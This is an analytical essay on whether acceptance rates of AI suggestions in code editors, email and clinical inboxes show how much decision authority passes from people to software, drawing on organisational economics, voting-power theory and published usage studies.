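# Acceptance rates of AI suggestions as a measure of transferred decision authority

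## How people accept suggestions in code editors, email and clinical inboxes

Many programs now suggest text to people before they write it. A code editor proposes the next lines of code, an email service proposes a reply, and a hospital's record system proposes an answer to a patient's question. The person can accept, change or ignore the suggestion, and the software usually keeps some record of the choice. Two common statistics come from these records. The acceptance rate is the number of suggestions people accepted divided by the number shown. The edit rate is how much of an accepted suggestion people changed before the text was final.

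Companies mostly use acceptance rates to judge whether a product works. GitHub, which makes the coding assistant Copilot, tells customers in its guide to usage metrics that the acceptance rate helps them see whether suggestions are "relevant and trusted". If people accept most of what a system proposes and change little of it, the system may also be settling much of what gets written. Decision authority (actual control over the result, whoever has the formal right to sign it off) would then have moved from the person to the software. To judge this more ambitious interpretation, it helps to know what a person physically does when "accepting" a suggestion, because the act differs between code editors, email and clinical inboxes.

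### Code editors

Copilot runs inside editors such as Microsoft's VS Code and uses a language model to predict what code comes next. As the programmer types, the suggestion appears in grey text at the cursor and may be the rest of the line or a whole block. According to the VS Code documentation, the Tab key inserts the text and Escape dismisses it. A key combination accepts only the next word, and a menu command accepts only the next line. When Copilot has more than one suggestion, a small toolbar lets the programmer switch between them.

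*Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022) describes the steps that came before the grey suggestion text in an early version of GitHub's plugin. The plugin looked for an "opportunity", a point where a completion might make sense (not in the middle of a word, for instance), and sent some of the surrounding code to a model on a remote server. If the programmer moved on before the model was ready, the plugin dropped the request. Otherwise, it applied further rules to determine how much of the model's output to display.

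In a tutorial in the VS Code documentation, the programmer types a comment, "Sum the numbers in the array. Return 0 for an empty array", then the first line of a function named `sumNumbers`, presses Enter inside the braces and pauses. Suggested code appears in grey, perhaps a loop that adds up the elements, though the exact code varies between attempts. Pressing Tab accepts it, whether or not the programmer has read it. The next step in the tutorial is to run the function on three arrays, one of them empty, and correct the code if any answer is wrong.

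By the time that suggestion appeared, the programmer had already fixed the function's name, its input and its answer for an empty array, leaving only the method of adding open. Other suggestions leave much more to the model, though the programmer accepts them with the same keypress. In GitHub's example for Visual Studio, the programmer types `int CalculateDaysBetweenDates(` and Copilot supplies the entire function body, including behavior nobody specified, such as what happens when the dates arrive in the wrong order.

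### Email

Google's Smart Reply, which began in an email app for phones, shows up to three short answers under an incoming message. *Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues, 2016) describes how the first version chose them. One neural network estimated whether the message was likely to get a reply from a phone, and about 89% of messages got no suggestions. For the rest, another network scored candidates from a prepared stock of common replies. A final step picked three, each with a different purpose, so that users wouldn't see three versions of "I'll be there".

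For the message "Can you join tomorrow's meeting?", the system suggests "Sure, I'll be there.", "Yes, I can." and "Sorry, I won't be able to make it tomorrow." The network's ten best candidates were all ways of saying yes, and the designers had noticed that it generally scored refusals low. To "give the user a real choice", they added a rule. If the leading suggestions include a positive reply but no negative one, the system runs a new search among negative replies only and puts the best one in third place. A person who taps the refusal is therefore choosing a reply that was put on the screen by the designers rather than by the model's ranking. None of the three suggestions lets a person say "yes, but I'll be late".

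Selecting a suggested reply starts a draft in some Google apps and can send the message immediately in others. In *Smart Reply comes to Inbox by Gmail on the web* (Kourim, 2016), selecting an option starts a reply that the user can edit or send, and *Save time with Smart Reply in Gmail* (Bullock, 2017) describes the same two choices for Gmail on phones. Gmail still works this way, although Google's Gemini model now writes the text and, according to Google, matches the tone and style of the user's past emails. In Google's text-messaging app, a tap has always sent the reply immediately. Android Authority's *Google Messages finally rolls out a better way to use Smart Replies* (2026) reports that a safer setting, "Tap to draft", arrived only in June 2026 and is off by default.

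### Clinical inboxes

At many hospitals, patients write to their doctors through a secure website called a patient portal, and the messages arrive in an inbox within the electronic health record. According to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, most live trials of AI drafts took place in the inbox of one supplier, Epic. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes the version that Stanford tried in the summer of 2023. One OpenAI model sorted each message as general, results, medications or paperwork. A second model then drafted a reply from the patient's message, details such as age and allergies, and the last clinic note. The clinician saw the message and the draft together, with buttons to start from the draft or from a blank reply.

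*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) reports that drafts at UC San Diego usually arrived in under a minute. If a draft took longer than four minutes, the physician saw the message without one. The paper also prints drafts beside the replies that physicians sent, which is rare in this literature and very useful.

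One patient wrote that their knee had improved but their elbow hurt. The AI's 103-word draft reply had a positive sentence about the knee and mentioned a possible x-ray or physical therapy referral for the elbow, to discuss at the upcoming appointment. The physician kept the sentence about the knee and replaced nearly everything else, writing that x-rays would probably not show much unless there had been an acute injury and asking the patient to come in for an examination first.

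Another patient was doing well on a weight-loss prescription and had found a pharmacy with a 1.75 mg dose in stock. The physician kept most of the AI's draft, including the good wishes for a trip to Thailand, but replaced an offer to write a new prescription for that dose, subject to an appointment to discuss it, with information about the dose's strength and side effects. The physician kept much more of the AI's wording than in the elbow case but still reversed the draft's only medical decision. Both patients' messages ended with the same notice that software had generated part of the message and that the physician had reviewed and edited it.

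### What a log can hold

Put side by side, the three interfaces produce roughly the same series of events, though each product records its own selection of them.

| Event | Code editor | Email | Clinical inbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | Model returns a completion | Model picks up to three replies | Model writes a draft soon after the message arrives |
| Shown | Grey text appears | User opens the email and reaches the suggestions | Clinician views the message |
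| Accepted | Tab | Tap on a suggestion | Click on "Start with Draft" |
| Passed over | Escape, or typing something different | Typing a reply from scratch, or not replying | Click on "Start Blank Reply" or the usual reply button |
| Edited | Gap between the accepted text and the file some time later | Gap between the suggestion and the sent reply | Gap between the draft and the sent reply |
| Deleted | Removal of the whole suggestion | Removal before sending | Removal before sending |
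| Sent | No clear equivalent, since code goes on changing | Send | Send |

Software can generate a suggestion that nobody sees. In the first Smart Reply system, users saw 78% of the distinct suggestions it produced in a day. Kannan and colleagues explain that some went unseen because people leave emails unopened or do not scroll to the bottom. Mandal and colleagues found, in *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), that the system at NYU Langone Health in New York drafted an answer to every patient message, including the 80% that never got a response.

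People also accept suggestions that they don't end up using. Ansible Lightspeed is a completion service for scripts that configure computers, and its log has separate entries for accepting, modifying and deleting a suggestion. *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (2024) reports that users deleted close to a fifth of the suggestions they had accepted, possibly because the suggestions appear in grey text that is hard to read and people pressed Tab to see them properly. Ziegler and colleagues check whether accepted text is still in the file, unchanged or mostly unchanged, after 30, 120, 300 and 600 seconds. In hospitals, the nearest equivalent to pressing Tab is clicking "Start with Draft", which Garcia and colleagues count as "draft used". *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, from a Dutch hospital, has a category for clinicians who clicked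 it and then kept less than a tenth of the draft.

Logs also record timing. Garcia and colleagues define read time as the seconds between a clinician's last opening of the message and the click that begins a reply, and write time as the seconds from that click to sending. A plugin in *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025) uses timing as a rough sign of attention. It treats any rejection within 0.3 seconds as "blind" because pilot studies suggested that people who dismiss code that quickly have not considered it. A quick acceptance is harder to interpret because some people accept first and read afterwards. A long read time is also ambiguous, since it might reflect careful reading or an interruption.

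### What no log holds

The clearest study of this gap is *Reading Between the Lines*, by Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022). The Copilot log they used recorded when a suggestion appeared and when the programmer accepted it, rejected it or browsed to another, but not what the programmer was thinking between those events. So they had 21 programmers work on a short task. Straight afterwards, each programmer watched a recording of the session and labelled every stretch between two logged events with what they had been doing, such as checking a suggestion, thinking about new code or waiting.

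Checking suggestions took more time than any other activity, 22.4% of the average session. Programmers also labelled 61 stretches as "deferring thought", meaning that they had accepted a suggestion without properly verifying it and planned to come back. They later edited the code with a probability of 0.53 in these cases, against 0.18 when they had verified the suggestion first. Both kinds of acceptance look the same in the log. The distinction between them seems hard to dispute, but the exact figures deserve little weight because the sample is small, it comes from one large organisation using the August 2022 version of Copilot, and the labels depend on people's memory of what they were thinking a few minutes earlier.

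Logs also don't contain what the person would have written alone. Someone who taps "Sure, I'll be there." may have been about to type those words, or may have wanted a polite way out of the meeting and found agreeing easier, and the log entry is the same either way. More detailed logging wouldn't help, because once the suggestion is on the screen, nobody can observe the reply the person would have written without it. The elbow case has the same problem, though it is less obvious there. The physician rejected the draft's idea of an x-ray, but the reply still includes a sentence about x-rays. The patient may have asked about them, the physician may have planned to bring them up anyway, or the physician may have mentioned them only because the draft did.

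### From a line of code to a set of changes

All of this assumes that a suggestion is short enough to read before accepting it, which is becoming less true in programming. VS Code already has "next edit suggestions", which propose a change elsewhere in the file based on what the programmer just changed. The first Tab jumps to the place and the second accepts the change. Coding agents go much further. They take an instruction in ordinary language and carry it out over many steps, editing files and running commands. Truell, who runs Cursor, a company that sells an AI code editor, uses the heading "From Tab to agents" for this shift in *The third era of AI software development* (2026).

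With an agent, the person may accept a set of changes across several files or permit an action such as installing a package, so there is no single sentence or line to compare with a draft. Sometimes the agent writes directly to the files, and the person does nothing equivalent to pressing Tab. Often the work arrives as a pull request, a bundle of changes that someone reviews and then merges into the shared code. GitHub's current metrics reflect this by counting lines added and deleted and pull requests created by Copilot, alongside the acceptance rate. GitHub also separates "code first" users, who work with completions and agent edits inside the editor, from "agent first" users, who hand work to an agent outside it. Two active days in four weeks are enough to put someone in the second group. Pull requests are probably growing too. Cursor reported in 2026 that the median pull request among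 its users had more than doubled in size since the first week of January. This is a vendor's figure about its own customers, and it does not separate the agent's lines from the person's.

A count of accepted AI suggestions can go up by one when someone presses Tab to complete half a line of code, taps the suggested reply "Sure, I'll be there." or merges a pull request that changes forty files. It is unclear whether such counts show who made the decision.

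## What it means for the system, rather than the person, to decide

A doctor who sends a reply that software drafted still has the right to change every word of it, but having that right is different from determining what the reply says. The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over decisions "real authority". In their first example, a company's shareholders have limited control over the board of directors, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp the projects that their divisions propose.

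In this account, real authority depends mainly on who knows what. A boss can always reverse a subordinate's choice, but has little reason to if the subordinate knows far more about the matter and wants roughly the same result. A boss with too much to oversee therefore loses control without giving up any rights. A doctor with a full inbox could lose control in the same way.

### A principal, an adviser and a proposal

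Aghion and Tirole model this with two people. The principal has formal authority. The adviser (the paper's term is "agent") investigates several projects and proposes one. At first, neither knows what any project would bring. With probability *e*, the adviser's research succeeds and he learns everything about all the projects. Otherwise he learns nothing. The principal can do her own research, which succeeds with probability *E*. Each can improve the odds by working harder, but would rather avoid the extra effort.

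The principal and the adviser may prefer different projects. If the principal's favourite project goes ahead, she earns a profit *B*. If the adviser's favourite goes ahead, the principal earns *αB* on average, where *α* is between 0 and 1 and measures how far their interests agree. In the simplest version of the model, only two projects are worth considering, and *α* is the probability that both people prefer the same one.

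If the principal's research succeeds, she chooses her favourite project, whatever the adviser proposed. If it fails and the adviser has a proposal, she accepts it, because a proposal from someone with partly shared interests is better than doing nothing, and picking a project blindly could be disastrous. If neither has learned anything, no project goes ahead. Before subtracting the cost of her research, her expected profit is

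*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*

The first term covers the decisions she makes herself. The second covers the decisions that the adviser in effect makes for her.

Suppose the adviser makes 100 proposals. The principal checks 30 of them, accepts the 15 that match what she would have chosen, and overrules the other 15. She accepts the remaining 70 without checking. The acceptance rate is 85%, but the adviser had real authority over only 70 of the 100 decisions. The principal made the other 30 herself, including the 15 where she agreed with him. If she checks a share *E* of the proposals and agrees with a share *α* of those she checks, the acceptance rate is 1 − *E*(1 − *α*) and the adviser's real authority is 1 − *E*.

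Aghion and Tirole aren't entirely consistent about the 15 cases of informed agreement. They define the principal as having real authority if she is informed and the recommendation does not suit her, and the adviser as having it "otherwise". Read strictly, that definition would give the adviser real authority in all 85 acceptances. But in their introduction, they say that formal authority prevails whenever the principal is informed, and that her choice "may or may not coincide" with the proposal. The introduction's version makes more sense, because a principal who has studied the options and prefers the proposed one would have chosen it without an adviser.

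The same acceptance rate can come from very different working relationships:

| Proposals the principal checks | Checked proposals she agrees with | Acceptance rate | Decisions under the adviser's real authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | 85% | 80% |
| 30% | 50% | 85% | 70% |
| 75% | 80% | 85% | 25% |
| 100% | 85% | 85% | 0% |

The principal in the last row examines every suggestion, and her adviser is usually right by her standards. An observer couldn't distinguish her from the principal in the top row, who barely looks, by acceptance rate alone. The observer would also need to know how often each one checks.

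The model also explains why people check less in some circumstances. The principal does less research when she has less at stake, more subordinates to supervise, or an adviser who is more likely to have a proposal that suits her. Urgency has the same effect. Aghion and Tirole mention the outside members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they only become involved once it arrives. Checking may also change abruptly. *Delegation and Verification Under AI (2026)*, a theoretical paper, distinguishes between doing the work by hand, delegating it to an AI and verifying the result, and delegating it without verification. Small differences in how reliably a worker can verify the AI's output can move that worker from one option to another.

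Some of this applies only loosely to suggestion software. The principal can only accept or overrule, whereas the doctors in the previous section mostly edited. In the model, agreement is also equally likely whether or not she checks, but real people presumably check the suggestions that look doubtful. And software has no career to advance, so *α* has to mean something simpler, such as the chance that a suggestion is what the person would choose after thinking about it.

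Aghion and Tirole consider measuring real authority by counting how often a principal overrules her subordinates. They warn that the count needs correcting for self-censorship, because a subordinate who expects a refusal may never make the proposal. Similarly, if a coding assistant withheld completions it scored as unlikely to succeed, its acceptance rate would rise even though nobody had given it more control.

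Courts sometimes have to infer who made a decision from how often a system's output is followed. EU data protection law has special rules for automated decisions, and in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores to banks, the EU's Court of Justice had to decide whether a score counts as a decision when the bank is the one that refuses the loan. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the court relied on the finding that an insufficient score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The court may well have been right about the banks, but the refusal rate would be the same if loan officers had studied every application and agreed with the score. The UK regulator's guidance, ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, sets a different test, which is whether the decision reflects "real human control over the end result". Merely formal review fails this test regardless of how often the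 reviewer disagrees with the system.

### Getting an outcome and bringing it about

In his 1980 essay *Is It Better to Be Powerful or Lucky?*, the philosopher Brian Barry drew a related distinction between getting what you want and causing it to happen. Lukes and Haglund (2005), in *Power and Luck*, quote his definition of luck as "the probability of getting what you want without trying". Decisiveness is the amount by which trying raises that probability, and success is the sum of the two. In Lukes and Haglund's example, if Mexico's interests happen to coincide more closely with those of the United States than Costa Rica's do, Mexico will get what it wants more often, but this makes it luckier than Costa Rica rather than more powerful.

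Voting theory defines success and decisiveness precisely. A voter is successful if the result is the one she voted for. She is decisive if she is successful and switching her vote would have reversed the result. Laruelle, Martínez and Valenciano (2006), in *Success Versus Decisiveness*, argue that researchers should distinguish between the two and judge voting rules by success as well as decisiveness.

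How often a person gets her way can differ greatly from how often her vote is decisive. Suppose a committee of three decides by majority, and each member is equally likely to vote yes or no, independently of the others. One member, Anna, is decisive when her two colleagues split, which happens in 50% of votes. In another 25%, all three agree, so she gets her way in 75% of votes. If her colleagues instead always vote together and happen to share her view in 75% of cases, she still gets her way in 75% of votes, but she is never decisive, because the pair would win without her.

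A record of Anna's successes would not distinguish between the two committees. Laruelle and Valenciano (2005), in *Assessing success and decisiveness in voting situations*, point out that measuring either success or decisiveness requires knowing both the voting rule and how the voters behave. A well-known formula converts one measure into the other, but *Success versus decisiveness* (2004), a draft of the 2005 article, proves that it works for every voting rule only if all combinations of votes are equally likely. People came to treat success and decisiveness as nearly the same because they kept studying that special case.

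An acceptance rate is a success rate, where "success" means only that the person's choice agreed with the system's suggestion. The system was decisive only if the output would have been different without it. The person is decisive in every acceptance, because they could have rejected the suggestion by pressing Escape. Both can be decisive about the same sentence, so the system can gain influence without the person losing an equal amount, although the word "transferred" suggests an equal exchange.

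The principal accepted 85 of the 100 proposals, 70 of them without checking, and the adviser had control over those 70. If she would have agreed with half of them after checking, as she did with the ones she examined, then his control led to a different choice from the one she would have made herself in only 35 cases.

Lukes and Haglund think that talk of luck can hide power. Their main target is Keith Dowding, who writes of "systematic luck" when a group gets what it wants without acting because of its position in society. *Resources, Power and Systematic Luck* (Dowding 2003) defends the idea against criticism from Barry himself. Lukes and Haglund reply that if outcomes keep matching someone's interests, chance can't be the whole explanation, partly because powerful people shape what others want. AI suggestions raise a small version of this problem. Gmail's suggested reply might match what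 a person was going to write because the model has picked up the style of their old emails, or because the person has started to write like the suggestions after a year of seeing them. The suggestion makes no difference on the day in either case, but in the second the software had already influenced the person.

### Giving the decision to a person or to an AI

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts the Aghion-Tirole model to a company that must give either its human worker or its AI the formal right to decide. The AI identifies the company's best project with probability *E*, at no extra cost. The human can work to identify their own favourite, and succeeds with probability *e*. Whichever holds the right to decide uses its own answer if it has one and otherwise takes the other's recommendation.

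An AI can settle a decision that formally belongs to the human. This happens when the human has learned nothing and the AI has a recommendation, which has probability (1 − *e*)*E*. It becomes more likely as the AI improves, because the human works less when the AI's recommendation is a more dependable fallback. The human works even less if the AI holds the formal right to decide, since the human's work then matters only when the AI has no answer. Athey and colleagues call this the temptation to "fall asleep at the wheel".

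The paper's simplest cost function shows how quickly control can shift to the AI. Here *β*, again between 0 and 1, is how much the human gains from the AI's preferred project compared with their own. When the human is in charge, their effort is *e* = 1 − *βE*, so the AI settles *βE*² of all decisions. If *β* is 0.5 and the AI finds an answer 40% of the time (*E* = 0.4), the human's research succeeds 80% of the time and the AI settles 8% of decisions. If the AI improves until it finds an answer 80% of the time, the human's success rate drops to 60% and the AI settles 32% of decisions. Doubling the AI's success rate therefore quadruples the share of decisions it settles, while the human's formal authority is unchanged.

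This result is purely theoretical, and the exact figures depend on the cost function, though the direction of the effect is more general. Athey and colleagues conclude from it that a company should give the AI the final say when its workers' interests differ sharply from its own. Where human effort is valuable, though, the company may do better to leave the human in charge, to use a less reliable AI than it could have, or even to choose an AI whose recommendations are unwelcome, so that workers try harder to avoid them.

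The paper assumes that the human and the AI always favour different projects, so a human who has done the research never picks what the AI recommended. Every acceptance would then be deference, and the acceptance rate would measure the AI's real authority exactly. This assumption simplifies the paper's analysis of incentives, but it needs care when applied to acceptance rates because it leaves out people who already wanted the suggested text.

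Deference can also be a considered choice. *When Thinking Pays Off (2025)* models someone who gains a reward for a correct answer, incurs a penalty for a wrong one, and counts the effort of working the problem out as a loss. This person accepts the AI's answer when its chance of being right is above their own, or below it by less than the effort divided by the sum of the reward and the penalty. With a reward and penalty of 10 each and an effort of 2, that limit is 0.1, so someone who would be right 90% of the time alone will accept an answer from an AI that is right 82% of the time. Accepting a suggestion therefore doesn't show that the person thought it was better than their own work would have been.

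### The sentence someone was about to type

A person answering an email is about to type "I'll send it on Friday" when those exact words appear in grey. She reads them and presses Tab. The log records an acceptance, and a measure based on share of output would credit the system with the whole sentence. But she had already decided what to say and when to send the document, so the system had success without decisiveness. Real authority stayed with her, and the system only saved her some typing.

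Suppose instead that she presses Tab without reading, and the suggestion happens to match what she had in mind. The text and the log entry are the same as before, and the system again made no difference to the result. But the system controlled the sentence, because if it had suggested Thursday, she would have promised Thursday.

She might also read a suggestion that differs from what she planned, such as "I'll send it on Friday, and you can have a rough version today." She hadn't thought of offering a rough version, but she likes the idea and accepts. The system clearly changed the email, but it would be strange to say that it decided what she would promise, because she considered the suggestion and could have rejected it. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science (2026)* gives a reasonable standard for this kind of approval. The person must be able to inspect the evidence, ask for further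 checks and genuinely override the recommendation.

The system clearly decides on the Thursday when she doesn't read the suggestion. The suggestion is decisive because it differs from what she would have written, and the system has control because she sends the text without examining it. In the other cases, only one of these conditions holds. An acceptance rate can show that the system settled what the text says only if the accepted suggestions meet both.

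### Five premises

People who treat an acceptance rate as the share of the output that the system decided rely on five premises, which they usually don't state.

1. What the person accepted survives into the final output.
2. It replaced something different that the person would have written.
3. Suggestions that the person did not accept left the person's own decision untouched.
4. The person would not have stopped a wrong suggestion.
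5. All acceptances carry equal weight.

Suppose a programmer sees 100 suggestions and accepts 60, and someone concludes that the system made 60% of the decisions those suggestions covered.

If accepted text doesn't survive (premise 1), the figure is too high. If the programmer deletes or rewrites 12 of the 60 before finishing, for example, only 48 could have decided anything. Counting the surviving words doesn't fully solve this, because a person can keep most of the wording and still change the decision. The physician who answered the patient travelling to Thailand kept most of the draft but reversed its only medical decision.

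Premise 2, displacement, is that the accepted suggestion differs from the unassisted output, which is the text the person would have written with no suggestion on the screen. If half of the 48 surviving suggestions were what the programmer was going to type anyway, the system changed the code in 24 cases. If every suggestion matched the unassisted output, the system could write all the code, with 100% acceptance, without changing the result. Checking this premise is difficult, though not hopeless, because it requires estimating text that nobody wrote.

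If premise 3 fails, the acceptance rate can instead understate the system's authority. Of the 40 suggestions the programmer rejected, 10 may have changed what she wrote next, by giving her an idea or by drawing her attention to one approach before she had thought of another. Similarly, whoever wrote the short menu of replies has narrowed the choice of the person picking from it. Aghion and Tirole's model excludes this influence, because an informed principal chooses her favourite project regardless of what the adviser proposed. The acceptance rate is therefore an upper limit on the adviser's authority in the model, but not for real suggestions, since someone who rejects everything may still write under the system's influence.

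Premise 4 distinguishes a person who defers to the system from one who uses it as a source of ideas. Suppose that, of the 24 surviving suggestions that changed the code, the programmer examined 16 closely enough that she would have caught a mistake. The system supplied the text in those cases, but she controlled whether it went in. The system had both control and an effect in only the other 8. The log can't show which group a correct suggestion belongs to, because the premise concerns what she would have done with a wrong one. Her rejections are weak evidence too, because someone may often reject clumsy code and still miss a subtle error. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle (2026)* recommends examining rejection and correction rates to verify that human supervision is real, but warns that a high correction rate doesn't necessarily indicate good oversight and that reviewers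 also need to look at individual cases.

So far the system's share has fallen from 60 decisions to 8, plus an uncertain amount for the 10 rejected suggestions that still had some influence. This count still treats every suggestion as equally important (premise 5). The system decided almost nothing if the 8 are closing brackets and variable names, but if one of them is the function that calculates what each customer owes, accepting it may have decided more than the other 59 acceptances combined.

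## Acceptance rates and what they count

The programmer in the last example accepted 60 suggestions out of 100, so her acceptance rate was 60%. To calculate a rate from real logs, companies and researchers have to decide what counts as a suggestion, what counts as accepting it, and how to treat times when the software offered nothing. They make these choices differently. One classroom log gives a rate of either 25% or 50%, depending on whether a suggestion that a student accepted and then changed counts as accepted.

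### What the acceptances are divided by

Acceptance rates for code usually use the number of suggestions shown as the denominator. Ziegler and colleagues and GitHub both do this, as does *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026), a paper from JetBrains, which makes code editors.

Other denominators give very different rates. In the early 2022 data that Ziegler and colleagues analysed, the Copilot plugin found an average of 13,085 opportunities per user over four weeks, meaning points where it might have offered a completion. It showed 1,872 completions, and the user accepted 504. Dividing acceptances by completions shown gives 27%, which describes how people treat the suggestions they see. De Moor and colleagues were still using that figure as a benchmark in 2026. Dividing by opportunities gives 4%, which describes how often users took the system's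 text when it might have offered some.

A third option is to divide acceptances by everything the model generated. At JetBrains, only 31% of the model's completions reach the screen, and users accept 31% of those, or about 10% of everything generated. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) used this denominator in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, a study of 66,329 suggestions at a large technology company. They defined each developer's acceptance ratio as the share of generated suggestions the developer accepted. In a product that hid as many completions as JetBrains does, that ratio would be about a third of the usual rate per suggestion shown.

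Counting lines rather than suggestions changes the result again. *Experience with GitHub Copilot for Developer Productivity at Zoominfo* (Bakal, Dasdan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company's developers, more than 400 of whom had Copilot, accepted 33% of suggestions but only 20% of lines. If both percentages describe the same suggestions, the accepted ones were on average about half as long as the ones developers didn't accept. Accepting only part of a long suggestion would also widen the gap between the two rates.

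JetBrains' main measure of quality is the ratio of completed code, which is the number of characters inserted by completion divided by all the characters written. Suppose a programmer types 600 characters and inserts 400 more by accepting ten completions. Her ratio of completed code is 40%. Her acceptance rate is 83% if the editor showed her 12 completions, and 10% if it showed her 100. The ratio is closer than any per-suggestion rate to the system's share of the output, because its denominator includes what she wrote without help. It is not exactly that share, because it counts characters when they are inserted, and some are later deleted or changed.

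Kannan and colleagues call the fraction of messages for which people used Smart Reply their most important measure of the whole system, and put it at 10% of replies sent from phones in Google's Inbox app. A year later, Strope and Kurzweil (2017) reported about 12% in *Efficient Smart Reply, now for Gmail*. These percentages include replies to emails for which Smart Reply had suggested nothing, so they are not enough to calculate how often people accepted a suggestion when they had one. For example, if half of all replies went to emails with suggestions, a 10% rate would mean people used a suggestion in 20% of those replies, but if only a fifth did, it would mean 50%. The 12% may also include replies that users edited into something else before sending.

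The user can select only one of the three suggestions, so someone who answers every such email by tapping a suggestion has an acceptance rate of 100% per email and 33% per suggestion.

Hospital studies usually call their measure a utilization rate. In Stanford's 2023 trial, this was the number of times a clinician clicked "Start with Draft" divided by the number of replies for which a draft was available. The denominator left out messages the clinician read but didn't answer. It also left out a quarter of the replies, mostly because the system did not handle messages that were in other languages, had attachments or came from someone writing on the patient's behalf. The NYU Langone study, *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*, gives an overall rate of 19.4% for 75 healthcare professionals.

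| Product and date | Numerator | Denominator | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot, early 2022 | Completions accepted | Completions shown | 27% |
| GitHub Copilot at Zoominfo, published 2025 | Suggestions accepted | Suggestions made | 33% |
| The same | Lines accepted | Lines suggested | 20% |
| JetBrains cloud completion, published 2026 | Completions accepted | Completions shown | 31% |
| Smart Reply in Inbox, 2016 | Replies written with its help | All replies from phones | 10% |
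| Smart Reply in Inbox, 2017 | Replies written with its help | All replies from phones | 12% |
| Stanford drafts, July to August 2023 | Replies started from the draft | Replies with a draft available, averaged over clinicians | 20% |
| NYU Langone drafts, October 2023 to August 2024 | Replies started from the draft | Probably replies with a draft available | 19.4% |

The Smart Reply figures are historical, since they predate Gmail's switch to Gemini. The word "probably" in the last row needs some explaining.

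### Drafts for messages that nobody answered

The uncertainty comes from the 80% of messages at NYU Langone that got a draft but no response. *New Research Reveals Uptake of AI-powered Messaging in Healthcare Settings*, a summary from NYU Stern, one of the institutions involved, says that providers started with the draft in 19.4% of cases "where a draft was shown". Taken literally, that phrase could include every message a provider opened, including those the provider didn't answer.

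The 19.4% most likely refers to the replies staff sent, not to all the drafts the system wrote. Suppose 100 messages arrive, each gets a draft, and staff answer 20 of them. If the 19.4% referred to all 100 drafts, about 19 of the 20 replies would have started from a draft, leaving almost none written from scratch. But NYU Stern describes providers as hesitant to rely on the drafts, and gives a median response time for replies written from scratch as well as for those that used a draft. If the 19.4% refers to replies, about 4 of the 20 started from a draft, and staff used about 4% of all the drafts.

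The 19.4% rate, which leaves out drafts for unanswered messages, is the better measure of how clinicians treat a draft when they're about to write a reply. A message that only says thank you may need no answer, and counting its draft as a rejection would make clinicians look more sceptical than they are. The 4% rate includes those drafts, so it is more useful for judging whether the system is worth running and how much unwanted text it puts in front of busy people. The NYU study raises the concern that drafts for unanswered messages add to the burden of review.

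The lower figure is also relevant to decision authority because whether to reply is a decision, and drafting a reply presupposes that one should be sent. No reply went out in four cases out of five. A rate that covers only replies leaves out those cases, which is fine as long as nobody presents it as the share of the whole inbox that the system handled.

### Averaging over people or over suggestions

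The Stanford figure of 20% is the average of 162 clinicians' individual rates, so it weights every clinician equally, however many messages they answered. The average clinician sent 59.4 replies for which a draft was available and started 8.6 of them from the draft, so pooling all the replies gives a rate of 14%. The pooled rate is lower because clinicians with higher rates tended to send fewer replies.

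The average of clinicians' individual acceptance rates can be much higher than the share of all their replies that started from drafts. Suppose one doctor answers two messages and starts both replies from the draft, a rate of 100%, while another answers 50 and starts two from the draft, a rate of 4%. Their average rate is 52%, but only 4 of their 52 replies started from drafts, a pooled rate of 8%. Something similar happened among Stanford's gastroenterology physicians and advanced practice clinicians, whose average rate was 24% and whose pooled rate was about 9%.

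The difference is much smaller in the Copilot data. The pooled rate is 27%, the average of the users' individual rates is 26%, and the median user accepted 24%. Programmers see far more suggestions than doctors do, so fewer programmers have extreme rates based on two or three decisions.

Averaging clinicians' individual rates is a sensible way to measure how willing a typical clinician is to use drafts. The pooled rate is a better measure of the system's share of the output because it counts every reply equally. It is often unclear which method produced a published rate, and at Stanford the choice changes the result by more than a quarter.

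### What counts as accepting

The numerator can be just as problematic. In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) recorded 55 students in a first-year Java course as they worked on a programming problem with a tool that suggested one line at a time, including a few deliberately wrong lines. They logged whether the student kept each suggestion unchanged, changed it after accepting it, deleted it after accepting it, or ignored it.

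| What the student did | Average number per student |
|---|---|
| Accepted and left unchanged | 18.4 |
| Accepted, then modified | 17.7 |
| Accepted, then deleted | 0.6 |
| Ignored | 36.3 |

The four averages add up to 73. If only unchanged suggestions count as accepted, the rate is 18.4 out of 73, or 25%. If every suggestion that went into the file counts, it is 36.7 out of 73, or 50%. Hutchison and colleagues use the stricter count and class a suggestion that a student accepted and then edited as a rejection. Most products record an acceptance when the user presses Tab, before any editing, so a commercial log of the same session would show a rate near 50%.

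The strict version's 18.4 accepted suggestions include an average of 1.3 that students typed out character by character without pressing Tab. The study calls this "slow accept", a behaviour that earlier researchers had seen in students using Copilot. A student who does it may be copying the suggestion or typing what they already had in mind. Without these cases, the rate falls to 23%.

Neither definition is clearly right for measuring decision authority. The strict definition counts an accepted line as a rejection if the student changes a variable name, even though the system still supplied the logic. Under the loose definition, a line that the student accepted and immediately rewrote counts the same as one they kept. The averages also obscure wide variation among students. Ten of the 55 never left a suggestion unchanged after accepting it with Tab, and the standard deviation for unchanged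 acceptances was 30.9, well above the average. A few students who accepted many suggestions must account for a large part of the total.

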